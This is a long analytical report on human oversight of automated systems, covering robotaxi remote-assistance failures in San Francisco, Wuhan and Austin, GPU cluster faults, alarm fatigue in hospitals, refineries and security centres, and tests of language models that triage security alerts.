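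Waymo finished updating its cars in November 2025 to prevent school-bus violations, but most of the violations that NHTSA knows about came after that date, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update was adequate. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. If that record holds, the problem took more than one update to fix.

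Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, expects many more such repairs, because driving depends on informal signals between people as well as on written rules. One Waymo car tried to pass a police patrol that was weaving across a freeway to slow the traffic. Most drivers would understand what the police wanted even if they had never seen this manoeuvre. Hogan thinks companies will have to solve these situations as they encounter them. That may be too pessimistic if a better model can handle many unfamiliar situations at once, but the closed-lane record shows that even a familiar situation can take several attempts to solve.

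Mechanical repairs can also fail to last. Faults in devices on one type of internal connection were negligible in an earlier version of Meta's system, but caused 18% of interruptions in the newer one. The drives with faulty firmware needed corrected software rather than new parts of the same design, so learned models are not the only components that can require an update to every machine. The more important difference is that a repair to a learned model is harder to check, because engineers can test a new drive against its specification but cannot list every form of road closure that a driving model has to recognise.

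### Faults with mixed causes

Many faults do not fit either column of the table. Wan and colleagues traced three symptoms in jobs with more than 2,000 GPUs over one month:

| Symptom | Infrastructure | User code |
|---|---|---|
| Job hangs | 21 | 5 |
| Illegal memory access | 21 | 41 |
| Impossible numerical value | 3 | 1 |

Replacing the machine after an illegal memory access would have been the wrong fix about two times in three. ByteDance's system therefore tries simple remedies in turn. It tests the machines, restarts the job, and returns to an earlier version of the code if the failure persists. A remedy that works also suggests the cause, although a restart can work by chance. Diagnosis can also cause faults. One diagnostic tool accidentally removed a setting that kept the GPUs' speed constant, which slowed training.

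The two kinds of fault are harder to separate in driving records. A car may plan a bad route because its planning software erred or because a sensor supplied inaccurate data, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that California's disengagement reports cannot show which. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used software to group the reports for 2023 by their wording and then assigned causes to the groups by hand. This method can organise the companies' explanations, but it cannot identify causes missing from the reports.

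Waymo's July filing on construction zones attributes the closed-lane errors to its automated driving system but does not separate errors caused by trained models from those caused by rules engineers wrote. The feature that kept cars from holding up buses may have been such a rule. A badly chosen rule can produce the same confident mistakes as a trained model, on every car that runs it.

A hardware fault can also become a model fault. If a fault in one server silently corrupts a model during training and nobody notices, every machine that later runs the model will have the same defect, even if its own hardware is healthy.

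### Alarms and staffing

The most consistent difference is that hardware faults recur on a particular machine, while a learned model's wrong decisions recur in a particular kind of situation. Detection also differs, but less consistently, because some hardware faults trigger no alert and some models signal that they need help.

It makes sense to make hardware alarms very sensitive if the response is automatic. When ByteDance's software cannot identify which machine has stalled a job, it may remove a group of eight, although usually only one or two are faulty. The other six or seven are false alarms, but they do little harm because spares take over and training resumes without anyone first checking each machine. If an operator had to check all eight, most of that work would be wasted.

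An alarm for wrong decisions has to use information from outside the model that makes them. For closed lanes, this could be a list of planned roadworks, and Waymo's June changes included better identification of roadworks. But such a list would miss a roadblock that police have just set up. The first car to enter a closed lane would also be a useful signal if someone could identify it quickly, because the company could then send other cars around the site before knowing why the first one failed. ByteDance similarly removes suspect machines before looking for the exact cause.

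Staffing should also depend on what causes the interventions. Spare machines cover most independent hardware failures, but a cluster still needs a few specialists who can spend days on an unusual one. In ByteDance's comparison, software took an average of 10 seconds to resolve a GPU memory error and 71 minutes to resolve an impossible numerical value. An average over all failures would therefore be a poor measure of the specialists' workload.

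A robotaxi fleet needs enough operators to handle sudden groups of requests from the same place. It also needs someone with the authority to close a road or a whole class of roads to its cars, because answering requests one at a time does not fix a weakness the cars share. A car that is confidently wrong does not send a request, so extra operators would not help unless someone or something else alerts them. Several cars can therefore drive into closed lanes on a day when operators receive few requests.

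## Alarm counts and operators' own accounts of the work

An alarm for decisions the system makes confidently but wrongly would help a robotaxi fleet only if an operator had time to act on it and still trusted it. Hospitals, refineries and computer security teams have used alarms for much longer than robotaxi companies, and many have ended up with far more alarms than their staff can answer.

### What makes an alarm useful

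Britain's Health and Safety Executive says in its guidance *Why is alarm management an issue?* that an alarm should be relevant to the operator, have a defined response and come early enough for the operator to carry it out before conditions get worse. The international standard IEC 62682 similarly defines an alarm as a sign of an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". By that definition, a message that a pump has stopped is not an alarm if the pump was supposed to stop, as the engineering company ABB points out in *Alarm Management* (2021).

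Operators do not always respond correctly even to good alarms. According to HSE's *Control systems*, safety engineers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the right action one time in ten. If a dangerous condition arose once a year and only the operator's response could prevent an accident, the plant could expect an accident about once a decade.

### The base-rate problem

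Like the aid that looked for rare dangerous commands, any accurate detector of a rare fault gives mostly false alarms. Let *p* be the share of checks in which a fault is present, *D* the share of faults the detector catches and *F* the share of healthy cases it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are real = pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

Suppose software checks 1,000 machines once an hour for a fault that is present in one check out of 10,000. It catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks on healthy machines. In a day it makes 24,000 checks, which include 2.4 faults on average, and raises about 240 false alarms, so about 99% of its alarms are false.

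Catching every fault instead of 99% of them would barely change this result. For half of the alarms to be real, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 healthy machines, which is roughly how often the fault occurs. If the fault were ten times rarer, the false-flag rate would also have to be ten times lower.

### Alarms in intensive care

The best public count of alarms comes from a hospital. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per occupied bed per day. A nurse looking after two patients would have heard one about every four minutes.

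Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 audible alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heartbeat produced a weak signal in most recording channels, accounted for 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still be false.

An alarm counted as false here if the monitor had misidentified the rhythm, but many correct alarms needed no action either. The monitors correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 502 times, but 334 of these episodes occurred in one patient whose implanted device ended each of them. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment. This alarm almost never required nurses to act, but they could not safely ignore it because all 12 of those episodes were life-threatening.

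Counts of patient-monitor alarms leave out alarms from other machines. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, observed a coronary unit for 40 hours and recorded 426 alarms, 47% of them from infusion pumps, ventilators and other equipment besides the patient monitors. The review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* cites an estimate that intensive-care nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms.

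### The Milford Haven refinery

One fault in a refinery can set off hundreds of alarms, whereas alarms from different hospital patients are mostly independent. On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and staff shut down every unit except the catalytic cracker. A valve in that unit had stuck closed, but the control system showed it as open. The operators tried for five hours to keep the unit running as alarms went off in rapid succession. Then a corroded pipe burst and released 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded and injured 26 people, according to *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2020).

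Excessive, poorly ranked alarms were only one of several causes of the accident. The company had also modified the pumping system without assessing the risk, and HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* notes that the control screens gave no overview of the process. Even with fewer alarms, the screen would still have shown the wrong position for the valve. But alarm specialists still use the case to explain why urgent alarms must be rare enough to stand out. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, published the first edition of its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999.

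Other plants have had similar alarm floods. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an Esso site where operators normally received 300 or 400 alarms a day. Investigators of one incident there counted 8,500 in a 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute.

### Alerts in security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports that analysts in these centres can face tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are real break-ins. At one minute each, 20,000 alerts would occupy 42 people for an eight-hour shift. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) attributes the overload to detection rules designed to miss as few threats as possible and to the limited number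 of analysts.

*CORTEX* (2025) cites research that puts the share of false alerts near 99% and industry reports that put it at 40–45%. The higher figure comes from a qualitative study of analysts' views, so it is closer to an expert impression than to a count. Estimates also depend on whether "false" includes accurate alerts that need no action, such as an unusual-login alert when an administrator on a business trip logs in from abroad at 3 a.m.

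### Limits on alarms and incidents

The table gives the main numerical limits on alarms in standards for industrial plants, and Google's limit for engineers who are on call to repair its online services. The industrial figures follow the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), and Google's figure comes from its *Being On-Call*.

| Measure | Limit | Reason |
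|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator | About 1 per 10 minutes | The operator needs about ten minutes to assess the problem, act and see the result |
| Peak alarms per operator | 10 in 10 minutes | Beyond this "flood" level, an operator cannot respond effectively |
| Time spent in a flood | Under 1% | Operators need alarms most when the plant is unstable |
| Mix of priorities | 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | Too many urgent alarms mean that the plant is unsafe or the ranking is wrong |
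| Incidents per 12-hour on-call shift (Google) | 2 | Each takes about six hours, including the follow-up |

The IChemE Safety Centre took the industrial limits from ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), known as ISA-18.2, and the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191. ANSI now lists the 2016 version of ISA-18.2 as historical, and EEMUA 191 has a fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), which includes a section on unoccupied and remote control rooms. Plants should therefore check the limits against the current editions.

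Both the industrial average and Google's limit correspond to a utilisation of 100%, because one ten-minute task every ten minutes fills an operator's time, as do two six-hour incidents in a 12-hour shift. If alarms arrived at random at that average rate and each took ten minutes, the queue would keep growing. Both figures therefore make sense only as ceilings. Google treats its limit this way and expects a typical shift to have no incidents.

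The flood limit is needed because a plant can meet the limit on average alarms and still have floods that overwhelm its operators. If independent alarms arrived at an average of one every ten minutes, the chance of more than ten in a given ten-minute period would be about one in 100 million. In practice, floods happen because correlated faults set off many alarms at once.

These figures are based on a large plant with a central control room. By the same reasoning, a robotaxi agent who needs 30 seconds per request could handle at most 20 in ten minutes.

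### Ways to reduce the load

The simplest remedy is to remove alarms that require no action. According to ABB, engineers had to justify every alarm until the 1970s because each one took up space on a panel, but now they can add one with a click. The San Francisco hospital had changed its alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a type of heart rhythm, from a silent message to two beeps. The alarm sounded 4,361 times in the month, and 95% of these alarms were false. Guidelines recommend no treatment even when the rhythm is real.

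ABB reports that a review of the alarms at an Egyptian gas plant reduced them from about 400 to 8 per ten minutes, and that shutdowns fell from 25 to 6 a year. ABB led the work and sells such reviews. There was no comparison plant, so other changes may have contributed. The new alarm rate was still eight times the recommended average.

A short delay can remove alarms for conditions that correct themselves. One of the San Francisco units used an alarm for a change in the heart's electrical signal that can indicate poor blood supply. The usual criterion requires the change to last at least a minute, but 91% of the 6,196 alarms ended sooner. Waiting a minute would have eliminated those alarms but delayed the remaining 542 by a minute.

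In the example of the 1,000 machines, raising an alarm only after two positive checks in a row would cut false alarms from 240 a day to 2.4 if the errors were independent. The errors probably would not be independent, since a dirty sensor is likely to give the same wrong reading an hour later. Alarms for real faults would also come an hour later.

A related method is a deadband, which keeps an alarm from sounding again until the reading has moved well back into the normal range. One patient in San Francisco, whose heart rate averaged 130–135 beats a minute, just above the alarm limit of 130, set off 15,433 high-rate alarms in six days. A deadband would probably have prevented many of them, as would raising the patient's limit to 150, which Drew and colleagues suggest.

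Grouping helps most with alarm floods, because it combines alarms that share a cause. Google wants the number of alerts to approach one per incident, so that the engineer can work on the problem instead of sorting duplicates. But to group alarms correctly, the software needs information about which ones belong together, and an unfamiliar fault may produce a combination that nobody anticipated.

Prioritizing alarms does not change their number, but it shows people which ones can wait. The software company Evernote pages an engineer only for problems that need immediate action, according to Google's *On-Call*. Other problems go into an email for the next working day, and informational events go to a dashboard. Evernote says its team now spends less time chasing brief faults and gets more sleep, but it gives no before-and-after counts.

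Operators can also silence a nuisance alarm themselves. Industrial systems let them "shelve" an alarm for a limited time, after which it returns automatically. Security teams often write permanent exceptions into their detection rules instead, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these accumulate and persist. An exception that was sensible when an analyst wrote it may later hide an attack.

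### Language models that triage alerts

Security teams have begun using language models to filter alerts before analysts see them. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on two sets of alerts. GPT-5 correctly classified 98 of the 100 alerts in one set and found four of the five attacks among the 35 alerts in the other. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found 54 of the 55 attacks across both sets but also kept 7 of the 80 false alerts.

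Half of the alerts in the larger set were real attacks, a far higher share than in normal working conditions. Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them real. At Claude's error rate, about 870 false alerts would remain along with the ten real ones. Analysts would have less than a tenth as many alerts to review, but 99% of them would still be false. GPT-5 made no errors on the 80 false alerts, but a sample that small cannot rule out an error rate of 3%, which would leave 300 false alerts a day. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

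A more recent test shows that such filtering can also hide real attacks from analysts. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model reviewed alerts that other software had already filtered, so that 57% of them were real. It closed about 90% of the false ones, reducing them from 32.7 a day to around 3. But it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it had been shown evidence of an attack. The original detectors had found 39 of 73 attacks, and the model removed 12 to 17 of those 39 from the analysts' queue completely.

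Letting the model close alerts was a poor trade. It hid at least 30% of the detected attacks and saved about five hours of work a day, assuming an analyst spent ten minutes on each false alert. Closing alerts automatically would make more sense in a centre with thousands of false alerts, where analysts would otherwise skip many of them. It might be safer for the model to rank alerts instead of closing them, so that an attack it ranked too low would stay in the queue. Analysts could also check a random sample of closed alerts to estimate how many attacks the model was missing.

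*CORTEX* divides an investigation among several cooperating models and reports substantially fewer false positives than a single model produced. That result alone does not show how many attacks the models missed.

### What operators say about alarms

Surveys and interviews can show how the work feels and why people stop responding, which alarm logs do not record. Their results do not always agree with what the counts suggest. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) notes that several studies link burnout among security analysts to the volume of false positives, along with workload and poor support from managers. But it also reviews a study by Kokulu and colleagues, which found that practitioners did not consider false positives a primary problem. They were more concerned about the gap between managers, who focused on metrics, and analysts, who wanted usable tools.

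Both findings could be accurate. People may stop mentioning a constant nuisance once they see it as part of the job, and an interviewer who asks about false alarms will hear more about them than one who asks what is wrong at work. Analysts are still the best source on some problems that alert counts can't reveal. Another study in the same review found that many written incident-response procedures lacked clarity and detail, especially for less experienced staff.

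Hospital researchers use the term "alarm fatigue" for the loss of sensitivity that comes from hearing too many alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that evidence for the exact relationship between the number of alarms and fatigue is lacking, and that researchers do not agree on how to measure fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German hospital with a 27-item questionnaire. Nurses who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer.

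Exposure may still be harmful, because the sample was small and the nurses whom alarms bothered most may already have cut their hours or left. People also cannot report alarms they have stopped noticing. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing.

### Where people look when they watch robots

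Eye tracking can record attention that people might not remember. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) had 12 people on a university campus watch recordings of two robots for eight minutes, with three camera views of each robot. The participants then replayed some of the moments when their eyes had moved between views and explained why they had shifted their gaze.

People glanced at a robot more than expected while it was handling objects and less than expected while it was idle or driving around. One participant felt bored when a robot got stuck and paid attention again only when it seemed to find something new. This is a problem for operators because a stuck robot may be the one that needs help. A fleet that relies on people to notice stopped robots would work better if the robots raised an alarm.

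The participants were not professional operators, and they were watching a recording, so they could not intervene. The experimenters had also asked them to talk to the robots to stay engaged, which may have affected where they looked. Professionals responsible for the robots might watch a stuck one more closely.

The explanations are less reliable than the eye-tracking data. Several participants were unsure whether they were remembering their reasons or constructing them after seeing what happened next. One could not tell whether the replay helped them remember or made them "fake remember". The explanations still show what people found confusing, such as a robot whose purpose they could not work out.

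### Low workload and readiness

The most widely used questionnaire about workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. A low performance rating means that they think they did well. In the full version, they also compare the six in pairs and choose the one that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, so the number of times a person chooses each item becomes its weight:

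workload = sum of (weight × rating) / 15.

Many researchers skip the comparisons and take a simple average of the ratings. For example, a safety driver who spends a quiet shift in a test car might give ratings of 20, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 15, for an average of 12.5. That average indicates a very low workload during the shift, but it does not show how quickly the driver would have braked if the car had made a mistake in the fourth hour.

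The performance rating can also mislead, because a driver who missed an error without realising it would still report having done well. The effort rating can mislead too. One driver may rate the shift as easy because their mind wandered, while another rates it as tiring because they worked hard to keep watching. The second driver has the higher workload score but is probably more ready to take over.

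Google regards too little work as a risk for its on-call engineers. Those who are away from live systems for long periods can become overconfident or underconfident, and they discover gaps in their knowledge only when something breaks. Google therefore wants everyone on call at least once or twice a quarter. With two people on call each week, a team can have at most 26 members if everyone is to have a turn each quarter. Google also sets a minimum of eight people for a team at a single site, so that nobody spends more than a quarter of their time on call.

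Practice can make up for some of the missing experience. Google's engineers role-play past incidents in an exercise called "Wheel of Misfortune", and the company holds a multi-day disaster drill every year. Unlike a questionnaire, a drill can show how long someone takes to find a fault and whether they choose the right response. It measures readiness for ordinary work less well if people know it is coming.

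## Incidents in which operators were overloaded, unreachable or wrong

Between December 2025 and March 2026, human help for robotaxis failed in three cities for three different reasons. In San Francisco, cars sent queries faster than operators answered them. In Wuhan, cars stopped in traffic and some passengers could not reach anyone. In Austin, an operator answered a car's query incorrectly.

### The San Francisco blackout

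On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The timeline below combines the account Waymo gave its regulator with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). SFMTA, which runs the city's streets and buses, also wrote on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments.

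| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo's cars begin to meet dark signals and cross them without notable trouble. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the way. |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power. |
| 5:00 pm | Requests to confirm that it is safe to cross rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down. |
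| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car. It arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service and tries to park its cars or bring them back. |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports about stuck cars than at any other time that day. |

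The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could usually handle them. Problems arose when a car requested confirmation and waited in the road for an answer that took longer than usual. Suspending the service stopped new rides but did not clear the cars from the streets, which is probably why reports to the city peaked after the suspension.

News reports exaggerated the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but Waymo had only 829 cars in the affected area at any point between noon and 11 pm. The larger number comes from counting stops of at least two minutes, of which there were 1,593, or about two per car. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

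A shortage of agents does not obviously explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer and each answer had taken 30 seconds, 70 agents, the number Waymo had on duty in February 2026, could have answered them all in 50 minutes. The crossings took place over many hours. However, Waymo has not said how many agents were working that evening, and they also had to help cars in other cities. Answers may have taken much longer than 30 seconds in such disorderly traffic, or only some agents may have held the certificate for this type of request.

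Smith suspected that the queue might have been part of the problem. He had seen companies in this industry with poor systems for ranking and assigning requests when there are more than the staff can handle. He also noticed in pictures from that evening that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are stuck in a line, helping the fifth achieves nothing until the first has moved, so a queue that treats each car separately can waste the agents' time when they are busiest.

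People trying to report a stuck car had to wait as well. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, the city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls took 156 minutes, mostly on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. On average, there was only about one call every ten minutes, which one dedicated person could nearly have handled. According to SFCTA, the county's transport planning agency, Waymo blamed the surge in requests from cars for the slow hotline as well. The hotline staff may therefore have depended on the same overloaded agents to get a car moving.

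During an earlier emergency, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

#### What Waymo changed

Waymo said that the confirmation checks dated from its early deployment and no longer suited the size of its fleet. Its main change was to make the cars request confirmation less often. Staff can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives every car there the context to cross dark signals more decisively. This is similar to answering a whole queue of stopped robots at once, as in the earlier twenty-robot example. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act before a backlog forms.

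Waymo has not published how often its agents told a car not to cross, so nobody outside the company can tell how much safety is lost when the cars request fewer checks. If agents almost always approved the crossing, the checks did little except add delay.

Waymo also told the city's supervisors in March 2026 that it could bring in more staff during a major incident, had given its hotline staff more training and now ranked problems by urgency. Its representatives could not say how many people it had added. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how the company could rely on agents in the Philippines during a local emergency. Waymo replied that their location had made no difference, which is plausible for cars that had already been waiting for minutes.

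These changes would not prevent every mass stoppage either, because a car with a flat battery needs a tow truck however quickly an agent answers. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars stuck in heavy San Francisco traffic during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations ran out of charge and had to be towed.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, began stopping on main roads and elevated highways in Wuhan. Police started receiving reports at around 8:57 pm (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*).

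At least 100 cars stopped, according to a traffic officer cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, while a later Chinese commentary put the number at 80 to 100. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, so perhaps a tenth of the fleet stopped. There is no public explanation of why these cars stopped and others did not.

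Some passengers got through to someone much more easily than others. A man whose car stopped on an elevated road, with lorries speeding past on both sides, found the SOS button useless, and his calls from the back-seat screen kept cutting off. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the shoulder, but he did not dare to get out until police and an Apollo Go driver arrived after 11 pm, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓*. Another passenger got through on the SOS line in well under a minute, heard that there was a network fault and walked away. The screen had displayed a message that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A third called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

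The doors worked throughout, so passengers could leave, but staying inside may have been safer on a fast road. Police reported no injuries, but according to 凤凰网's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the stopped cars caused several rear-end collisions.

#### The missing official finding

The only official finding so far is the police's preliminary finding of "system failure", a term that could cover almost any fault. On 2 April a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. In late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), and FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still had not.

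According to the commentary, the cars lost contact with the company's servers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. The commentary gives no source for this, but it fits what Baidu's staff told passengers about a network fault. It also fits the behavior of the car that later drove itself to the shoulder, which could evidently still drive. An unnamed industry insider quoted by Chinese media thought instead that an unexpected event had triggered a safety self-check. Both accounts could be partly right. A complete failure of the mobile network is unlikely, because at least one passenger's call from a stopped car got through.

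If the cars did lose contact with the servers, extra remote assistants could not have helped, and Baidu would have needed to send crews by road. Ten crews spending 20 minutes on each car (hypothetical figures) would have needed more than three hours to deal with 100 cars. The police rescued some of the passengers.

김 (2026) reports in *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* that Chinese media argued stopping may be the right response for one car but endangers the whole city when dozens do it together. A designer who tests one car at a time could easily miss this, because other drivers can steer around a single stopped car on an elevated road and a crew can go straight to it.

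#### Permits and a new standard

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. In April, three national agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own safety monitoring. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports, citing unnamed sources, that regulators also stopped issuing new licences, so companies could not add cars, start tests or enter new cities. The industry-wide review ended in late June, and permits gradually returned in July. By early August people could book Baidu's cars again in three outlying districts of Wuhan, although some users in one district waited a long time without getting a car.

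On 16 June, China's standards drafters completed a draft of a mandatory national standard for automated driving and prepared to submit it for approval. The draft requires the vehicle's own system to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. It covers passenger and goods vehicles at levels 3 and 4, according to Webull.

How much difference this would make depends on what counts as reasonable. According to the lost-contact account, the Wuhan cars responded by stopping on their own. A rule that accepts any stop would have permitted the whole incident, but one that requires a car to leave the traffic lane when it can would have prevented much of it. Smith has asked for a similar minimum in SAE's definitions.

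### The school bus in Austin

The third case involved one car, one question and one operator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed it from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB investigates accidents in the United States and recommends changes but does not regulate.

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, as Texas law requires. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

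The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited for an answer, a fourth driver passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The car set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, and none of them crashed.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent answered "No". The agent may have misread the video, misunderstood the question or clicked the wrong button. Other cars driving past may also have led the agent to think the bus was not loading.

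The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey raised two other possibilities, that the agent had no US driving licence or that a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The first looks unlikely because the agent was in Michigan, and the Waymo staff who could hold foreign licences were overseas. The second also looks unlikely because the car was standing still in front of a bus that had already extended its stop arms, so an ordinary delay would hardly have changed the information the agent received.

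#### Why the car accepted the answer

Zoox made the senator a stronger promise than Waymo did that its software would reject dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", while Waymo said only that its software can reject a suggestion.

The software can reject wrong advice when the car has its own evidence against it. If an agent proposes a path through a parked van, the sensors detect the van and the software can refuse the path. In Austin, the car requested help because its software could not tell whether the bus's signals were active, so it had no firm estimate to check the agent's answer against. The agent never told the car to pass the bus, but the software concluded from the agent's answer that it could go. A filter that looks for dangerous instructions may not flag a wrong fact as dangerous.

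The assurance is therefore least reliable in the situations where cars most need an operator's help. It still has some value, because an operator's wrong answer about a school bus does not switch off the software that avoids people and other vehicles. The car might well have braked if a child had stepped into the road, but the law requires drivers to stop before any child appears.

The wrong "no" sent an empty car past children boarding a bus, whereas a wrong "yes" would have kept it waiting a little longer. Waymo could ask a second agent to confirm any answer that releases a car from this kind of stop. If each agent were wrong once in 100 times and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. But both would see the same video and might misread it in the same way, so a second agent would help less than that. The extra check would also add to the queue, as the confirmations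 at dark signals did.

The car passed the school bus eight weeks after Waymo finished the software update meant to prevent such violations. It had stopped correctly before an agent's intervention set it moving. Better software could reduce how often a car needs an agent's help with a bus, but it would not correct an agent's mistake. In a list of school-bus violations, the case could easily be mistaken for another error by the driving software.

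### When police and firefighters move the cars

In San Francisco and Wuhan, public employees did some of the work that the companies' own operators could not do in time. San Francisco firefighters who find a robotaxi in their way can try several steps, each of which takes someone away from the emergency. They first signal to the car by hand. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone and ask a remote agent to move it. If the agent cannot, the company may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive the car away.

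Police or firefighters moved stuck Waymo cars at least six times in the months before late March 2026, according to Blasting News (2026). In August 2025, a Waymo car could not get past slow traffic near a fire beside a freeway in Redwood City, even with remote assistance. About half an hour after the call for help, a highway patrol officer drove it to a car park. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin.

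The city complained to Waymo at a public hearing the next day. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's emergency management department, said that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". A fire department chief added that crews could not always reach the company by phone, and that even when they did, its agents sometimes could not move the car. On the night of the blackout, the fire department received 801 calls, up from its usual 507 or so.

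Waymo apologised, accepted full responsibility for the communication failures that evening and agreed that the city relied too much on first responders to remove Waymo's cars. It has trained more than 30,000 first responders worldwide to deal with its vehicles, which makes each removal quicker but does not reduce the number of removals. The fire and emergency departments wanted Waymo's software to act directly on their messages about areas to avoid, which would keep some cars away from emergencies. Waymo's representative could not commit to this at the hearing.

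Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved during the blackout, but the city documented at least four and believes there were others that its staff did not record. Waymo's own crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars.

#### Rules on answering the phone

California's 30-second limit for answering first responders comes from a 2024 law, so it was already planned when a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline. The rule covers how quickly a person answers, but a car can keep blocking a street while its operator is on the phone. A company could comply by hiring more people to answer calls without adding agents or tow trucks.

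SFMTA wants companies to write emergency plans scaled to their fleet size, practise them with local agencies and share the number, length and location of stops. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings want additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. Cummings also wants federal rules to ensure backup remote operations. Koopman pointed out that an earthquake would have been a harder test than a blackout. After the Fourth of July breakdown, California congressman Kevin Mullin proposed a federal bill on company hotlines and training for first responders.

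State regulators have also begun to ask for plans. Staff at California's Public Utilities Commission had Waymo submit its procedures for keeping riders safe during disruptions while they were considering a request from the company, according to a commission letter (CPUC, 2026).

The Californian rule and the Chinese draft address different failures. More people answering phones would have helped the dispatchers in San Francisco, but in Wuhan they could not have restored a car's link to its servers. A car that can leave the lane by itself would have helped in both cities. Neither approach would have changed the agent's answer in Austin.

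### Counting incidents

The Austin video proves that wrong advice from an agent can get past a company's software, which a company could still dispute before January 2026. But agents could be wrong once in 100 answers or once in a million, because nobody outside the company knows how many answers they give.

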